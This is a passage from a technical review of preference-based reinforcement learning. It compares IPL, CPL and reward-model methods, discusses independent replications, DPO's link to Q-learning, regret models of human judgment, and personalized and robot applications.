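| Labels | Reward model | IPL |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| 1,000 | 48.1% | 48.9% |
| 2,000 | 46.3% | 55.1% |
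| 4,000 | 60.3% | 62.6% |

If IPL needed fewer labels than the reward-model method, its advantage should be clearest at 500 labels. There it was ahead on only two tasks, by 1.5 and 0.3 points, and it was almost 13 points behind on Button Press. Its largest lead was at 2,000 labels and came mostly from Plate Slide, where the reward-model method's success rate was 24%, down from 57% with 1,000 labels. Both methods were scored at their best point in training, which assumes that someone would know when to stop.

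IPL uses 278,537 parameters, about a fifth fewer than the 348,426 used with the reward model. The difference hardly matters at this size, since each run needed only one processor core. Hejna and Sadigh point out that it would matter more for language models, whose reward models can be huge.

The results also changed when Hejna and Sadigh limited both methods to about 14,000 parameters. With 500 labels, IPL reached 90% on Drawer Open, while the reward-model version reached only 13%. On Button Press, however, the reward-model version did better at all four label counts.

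The reduction in tuning is probably more useful. A reward model needs its own size, learning rate and stopping point. Training it too briefly or too long can hurt the policy, and finding the right length usually requires extra labels held out for validation. IPL replaces all these settings with $\lambda$.

### Independent tests

Three other groups compared IPL with a plain reward model while testing their own methods. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new Meta-World datasets from data that agents collected during training, because an offline agent can do well on some popular datasets even when the rewards are wrong. In *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) reused Kim and colleagues' human labels for the hopper and walker.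 In *Binary Reward Labeling*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used artificial labels on nine datasets of simulated running and walking. They drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so the worse segment was sometimes labeled as preferred.

The averages below are success rates for Choi and colleagues and normalized scores for the other two groups.

| Test | IPL ahead on | Reward model, average | IPL, average |
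|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, 500 labels | 3 of 8 | 40.4 | 23.8 |
| Choi and colleagues, 1,000 labels | 3 of 8 | 43.8 | 29.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | 1 of 4 | 77.7 | 68.1 |
| Xu and colleagues | 3 of 9 | 56.2 | 39.0 |

IPL did worse on average every time. The most surprising result was on Drawer Open, where Hejna and Sadigh had found the two methods almost equal with 500 labels, at 62% and 66%. On Choi and colleagues' recordings, IPL reached 19% and the reward model reached 98%. Those recordings came from agents that were still learning, while Hejna and Sadigh's included many expert runs, so IPL may depend more on good examples. No one has tested that explanation directly.

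Gao and colleagues didn't reproduce IPL's steadier results either. In their runs, its standard deviation averaged 15.1 points, against 12.6 for the reward model. Xu and colleagues found that IPL improved little with more labels, while the methods they compared it with improved significantly.

Uneven tuning doesn't easily explain why the plain reward model beat IPL. All three groups had more reason to tune their own methods, but IPL and the plain reward model were both only baselines for them. Implementation details may explain some of the gap, since Gao and colleagues found that choices such as how to scale the rewards had a large effect.

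Like IPL, another method without a reward model had trouble on the new datasets. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained the policy itself to agree with the labels and reported results at least as good as those of existing methods. In Choi and colleagues' test with 500 labels, their method averaged 15%.

Choi and colleagues kept the reward model but changed the questions. Their method compares each new segment with segments in a ranked list until it finds its place in the ranking. One answer can then imply several others, because a segment that beats the fifth in the list also beats everything ranked below the fifth. With 500 answers, this method and a different formula for turning scores into probabilities raised average success from 40% to 75%.

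*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the two approaches by computing implicit rewards from a Q-function, as IPL does, and training them to agree with a separate reward model. On Choi and colleagues' datasets, its average rank among five methods was 2.1, against 2.3 for the reward model alone and 3.1 for IPL. The IPL scores are the ones Choi and colleagues reported, so this isn't a fourth independent test of IPL.

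### The link to language models

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in the same year as IPL, also trains without a reward model, using comparisons of a language model's responses. Hejna and Sadigh argue that DPO is the one-step case of IPL, where the prompt $x$ is the state and the whole response $y$ is a single action. There is no next state, so the Bellman equation reduces to $Q(x,y) = r(x,y)$.

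For this argument they use a version of IPL that penalizes the policy for moving away from the original one, $\mu$. With the strength of that penalty set to 1, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\mu(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \quad\text{so}\quad r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)} + \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same amount to the rewards of any two responses to that prompt and cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO can therefore train the policy on the log ratios alone.

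Suppose the log ratios for two responses are 2 and 1. If the prompt is the same, the first response has a 0.73 chance of being preferred, whatever $Z$ is. If the prompts differ and $\log Z$ is 5 for the first and 7 for the second, the rewards are 7 and 8, so the second response is more likely to be preferred. DPO would miss this because it leaves out $\log Z$. IPL can compare segments that start in different states because it learns a Q-function. This argument is purely mathematical, and Hejna and Sadigh ran no experiments on language models.

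Hejna then helped extend the analysis to individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. With no discounting, the reward for each token is

$$r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1}) + \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

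where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the new model to it. Over a whole response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. The value at the end is zero, which leaves only the value of the prompt and the sum of the log ratios. With a shared prompt, that value cancels as well, and the result is the DPO loss again. The language model's raw scores for the next token then act as Q-values, so training on whole responses can still assign credit to particular tokens. Unlike IPL, this needs no separate updates to a value function.

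Robot segments usually start in different states and stop partway through a task, so their values don't cancel. Contrastive Preference Learning, a later method by Hejna and others, avoids this problem by assuming that people judge a segment by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best available behavior.

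## What people can answer, and what their answers mean

A program gave all the answers in the few-shot experiments described so far. People may find the same questions too hard, or may judge the segments by something other than total reward. Hejna and Sadigh looked into the first problem in 2022 by having people train agents.

### Training agents with real answers

One person, who knew both preference-based learning and the simulated tasks well, trained agents on four tasks. In Point Mass a dot has to reach an unknown point, and in Reacher the tip of a simple arm has to reach one. The other two tasks, Window Close and Door Close, came from Meta-World. For each task the expert trained two agents with the few-shot method and two with PEBBLE, running all four in parallel on one computer.

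| Task | Queries per agent | Time for all four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Point Mass | 36 | 22 minutes |
| Reacher | 48 | 28 minutes |
| Window Close | 64 | 45 minutes |
| Door Close | 100 | about an hour |

On the Door Close task, the expert answered 400 queries in an hour, an average of nine seconds each, including time spent waiting for the agents to train.

The few-shot agents earned higher rewards than PEBBLE's on Point Mass and Reacher. PEBBLE failed completely on Window Close but made real progress on Door Close, probably because an arm can close a door by slamming into it. The pre-trained reward model instead encouraged the agent to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh list this as a limitation of their method, since pre-training can make a reward model too rigid.

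Four users then tried Reacher, each training one agent per method with 48 queries. The few-shot agent did better for every user, but if the two methods were equally good, one would still win all four comparisons by luck one time in eight. The users were all familiar with robot learning, and they appear to include the expert from the first test. These tests show that a specialist can train an agent this way in under an hour, but they give little evidence about people who have never trained a robot.

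### Informative questions are often hard

Both methods pick pairs on which several reward models disagree. The models soon all score a closed window above an open one, so the pairs they still disagree on tend to differ only slightly. A program can still rank such a pair, but the two segments often look identical to a person.

On the two Meta-World tasks, the expert skipped fewer of the few-shot method's queries than of PEBBLE's and answered more of them correctly. In Hejna and Sadigh's example from near the end of training on Window Close, PEBBLE's query showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart, while the few-shot method's query showed a closed window and one that wasn't closed. Pre-training probably helped by getting the agent to handle objects early, which made its segments easier to tell apart. On Reacher, which has no objects to handle, the users found both methods' queries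 about equally difficult.

Hejna and Sadigh made three changes to help people answer:

- Users could skip a query instead of guessing, though a skipped query still counted toward the budget.
- The algorithm picked more pairs at random. On the Meta-World tasks, this was the first half of all queries.
- Agents trained for longer between sessions, 10,000 steps on Meta-World instead of 5,000, so that the next segments would better reflect what the reward model had learned.

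People still made mistakes. In the Reacher test, performance stayed reasonably good when at least 75% of a user's answers matched the true reward, and declined below that. With 48 queries, 75% accuracy means 12 wrong answers. The threshold is a rough estimate because it comes from only four users.

Later research addresses ambiguous queries directly. *CLARIFY* (2025), for example, uses people's preferences to learn a representation of whole segments, and ignores the label when someone can't tell two segments apart.

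### Do people judge by total reward?

Few-shot preference learning and IPL both assume that people tend to prefer the segment with more total reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Suppose the only reward is for reaching a goal, and neither of two segments reaches it. Both totals are zero, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will choose each equally often. But if one segment moves toward the goal and the other moves away, most people would surely prefer the first.

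The alternative comes from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They propose that people judge a segment by its regret:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the values under the best policy. Each term is the expected return lost by taking action $a_t$ instead of acting optimally. The negative of this loss, $A^* = Q^* - V^*$, is the optimal advantage. The regret model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each segment's total reward with its total advantage.

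Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and gets a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives. A segment of two steps toward the goal and a segment of two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2. The first segment has no regret. The second leaves the robot seven steps from the goal, so the whole trip will take nine steps instead of five, a regret of 4. The regret model gives the first segment a 98% chance of being preferred, compared with 50% under the total-reward model.

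Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a simulated grid world and found that regret predicted them better than total reward did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also led to policies that fit people's preferences better. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The total-reward model doesn't guarantee this, for example when each segment is a single step.

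The regret model also requires people to recognize good behavior, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. They have to judge the decision rather than the luck that followed, so buying a lottery ticket should still count as a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or interface design can influence which they choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores that idea.

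If people do judge by regret, Hejna and Sadigh's earlier methods may still work. A reward model trained on such answers will approximate the optimal advantage instead of the reward. Hejna and colleagues proved that using the advantage as a reward leads to the same best policy, at least when the agent gets a bonus for randomness, as in SAC. Their proof extends a result from *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) and assumes that the advantage is learned without error, which a few dozen answers can't ensure. They mainly object that running reinforcement learning on the advantage wastes work, because the advantage already shows which action is best in each state.

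### Contrastive Preference Learning

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) skips that step. With a bonus for randomness of strength $\alpha$, the best policy chooses each action with probability $\pi^*(a|s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$$

The optimal advantage is therefore just the scaled log-probability of the action. CPL puts this into the regret model, so that a segment's score comes from the policy $\pi$ itself:

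$$S_\pi(\sigma) = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t|s_t)$$

It then trains the policy directly on the labels, where $\sigma^+$ is the preferred segment and $\sigma^-$ the other one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{S_\pi(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S_\pi(\sigma^+)} + e^{S_\pi(\sigma^-)}}\right]$$

In an example with two-step segments and $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, the policy gives the preferred segment's actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, whose product is 0.2. It gives the other segment's actions probabilities of 0.2 and 0.25, whose product is 0.05. The predicted chance of the actual label is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8, and the loss is 0.22. Training reduces this loss by making the preferred actions more likely relative to the others. This is supervised learning, with no reward model, critic or Bellman equation.

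CPL also doesn't need IPL's penalty to set the overall level of the rewards, because adding a constant to every log-probability would stop the probabilities from adding up to 1.

However, the labels give no information about actions that appear in neither segment. Suppose a state has three possible actions, and the data compares only the first two, each of which wins half the time. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a loss of 0.69. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 has the same loss, even though it usually picks the action nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the losses become 0.88 and 1.43, so training favors the policy that sticks to the recorded actions. This keeps the agent away from unknown actions, but the recordings still have to contain good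 actions.

### How well CPL works

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six Meta-World tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. A program labeled segments of these recordings by estimated regret. The main baseline trained a reward model on the same labels and then ran Implicit Q-Learning. With 10,000 comparisons and object positions as input, CPL did better than the baselines on five of the six tasks. With camera images as input, CPL and the main baseline were about equal on most tasks, but CPL used 2.1 million parameters to the baseline's 9.6 million and trained in 10.2 hours rather than 16.5.

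CPL did even better when the program compared every pair among 2,500 segments, about 3.1 million comparisons. A person couldn't make that many one by one, although a full ranking of the segments would contain the same information. CPL simplifies training, but these tests don't show that it needs fewer answers.

A smaller test used four of Kim and colleagues' datasets with 100 or 500 human labels each:

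| Dataset | Preference Transformer | Reward model | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, with expert data | 110.2 | 99.9 | 109.2 |
| Walker, practice data | 76.6 | 71.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, with expert data | 86.7 | 88.6 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, practice data | 78.9 | 60.2 | 72.4 |
| Average | 88.1 | 80.1 | 84.8 |

CPL beat the plain reward model on average, but the reward model's score may have been unusually low. It averaged 87.8 on the same four datasets in the IPL experiments, which would put it ahead of CPL. Because there were so few labels, Hejna and colleagues also helped CPL by first training a separate model to predict people's preferences between whole segments, then using it to label many more pairs. They suggest that CPL did badly on the walker's practice data because the one person who labeled it followed rules planned in advance, which may not match regret.

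### Disputes and extensions

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) disputes CPL's claim that negative regret and optimal advantage are the same. Optimal advantage assumes that the agent acts perfectly after the action in question. Under the paper's definition, regret also depends on the policy that produced the segment. Suppose the best possible value in a state is 10, and a clumsy agent takes the right action but goes on to earn only 6. The optimal advantage is 0, but the negative regret is −4. Training that ignores this difference can treat poor behavior as optimal and produce a worse policy. The proposed method therefore accounts for which policy produced each segment.

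*SP3O* (2026) argues that the regret model expects too much of people because they would have to know or estimate the advantage of each action. It proposes a preference model that falls between total reward and regret, which includes a form of Q-function but assumes less knowledge of how the environment works. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) defends regret, arguing that it is a sound objective even when actions have no random effects. It applies regret to language models, including to feedback on intermediate reasoning steps.

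Other researchers have used CPL to train safer agents. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) supplement preferences with labels that mark each segment as safe or unsafe. Their method learns from the preferences under a constraint based on the safety labels, without modeling reward or danger. They report safe policies with high rewards on simulated control tasks, and better results than methods given the true rewards and costs. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) also uses CPL, because CPL avoids the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

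### When people want different things

Two people may answer differently because they want different things, but all these methods can treat such disagreement as error. Hejna and Sadigh noted in 2022 that pooling answers from many users would make labels less consistent and left the problem to future work.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, apply MAML to it. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, treats each user of a language model as a separate task, much as Hejna and Sadigh treated each robot task. A user's reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a weighted sum of two shared reward functions:

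$$r_i(x,y) = w_{i,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + w_{i,2}\,\phi_2(x,y)$$

The inner update starts from shared weights and adjusts only $w_{i,1}$ and $w_{i,2}$, using a tenth of user $i$'s training labels. The outer update uses the remaining labels to improve the starting weights and both shared functions, with more emphasis on users whom the adapted model still predicts badly. Adapting the model to a new user then requires only a small adjustment to the two weights.

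Cai and colleagues tested this on PRISM, a set of conversations in which people chose between chatbot responses, and on choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Each new user supplied about three conversations on PRISM or 50 labels on Reddit. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a new user's choices. The two Reddit rows differ in how many labels each user in the training group supplied.

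| Test | One model for everyone | Best other personalized method | Meta Reward Modeling, older features | Meta Reward Modeling, newer features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 64.2% | 64.5% | 64.9% | 65.2% |
| Reddit, 100 labels | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| Reddit, 150 labels | 68.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 69.8% |

Cai and colleagues emphasize gains of about 1.5% over the best competitor, but they used features from a newer pre-trained model to get them. With the older features that most of the competing methods used, the lead is only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Meta-learning does seem to help. When Cai and colleagues trained each user's weights separately, accuracy on new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, which is lower than with a single model for everyone.

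For the worst-predicted tenth of new PRISM users, accuracy was about 38%, worse than guessing. Some of these users' scores may be low by chance, since each user had few test conversations. Cai and colleagues measured only how well the model predicts choices, and didn't test whether people prefer the responses of a language model trained with it.

*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) treats each language as a task and learns starting weights that adapt quickly to a new one. Such weights matter most when labels are scarce. With only 100 comparisons in a new language, the method improved win rates by up to 33.4% over the baselines, as judged by a reward model. With 40,000 comparisons, the larger of the two language models tested did better after ordinary training on several languages at once.

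### Four queries for a walking robot

In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) adapt a four-legged robot's walk to what a user wants. They report good results with as few as four queries. The user asks for a "happy" walk, for example, and GPT-4 proposes several versions. The user watches and ranks them, and the system fits a reward to the ranking.

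A query here appears to mean one proposed walk, so ranking four walks gives six pairwise comparisons. The system also treats a preference for one walk over another as holding for every short stretch of the two, which gives it many more training examples. That seems reasonable for a steady walk but would be a poor assumption for a task with stages.

In simulation, with a program doing the ranking, the mean squared error in the learned settings was 0.223, compared with 0.455 when the candidates were random and 0.821 when GPT-4 chose the settings without any feedback. In tests, human users preferred the method's walks to those of competing methods 76% of the time.

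The system needs so few answers because it has to learn only five numbers: speed, the tilt of the body, and one number for each of three gaits. Clark and colleagues had already trained a policy that can carry out any combination of these, so the robot needs no further training once the system has learned them. The few-shot method's task is harder because it has to adapt a whole neural reward model and then train a new policy.
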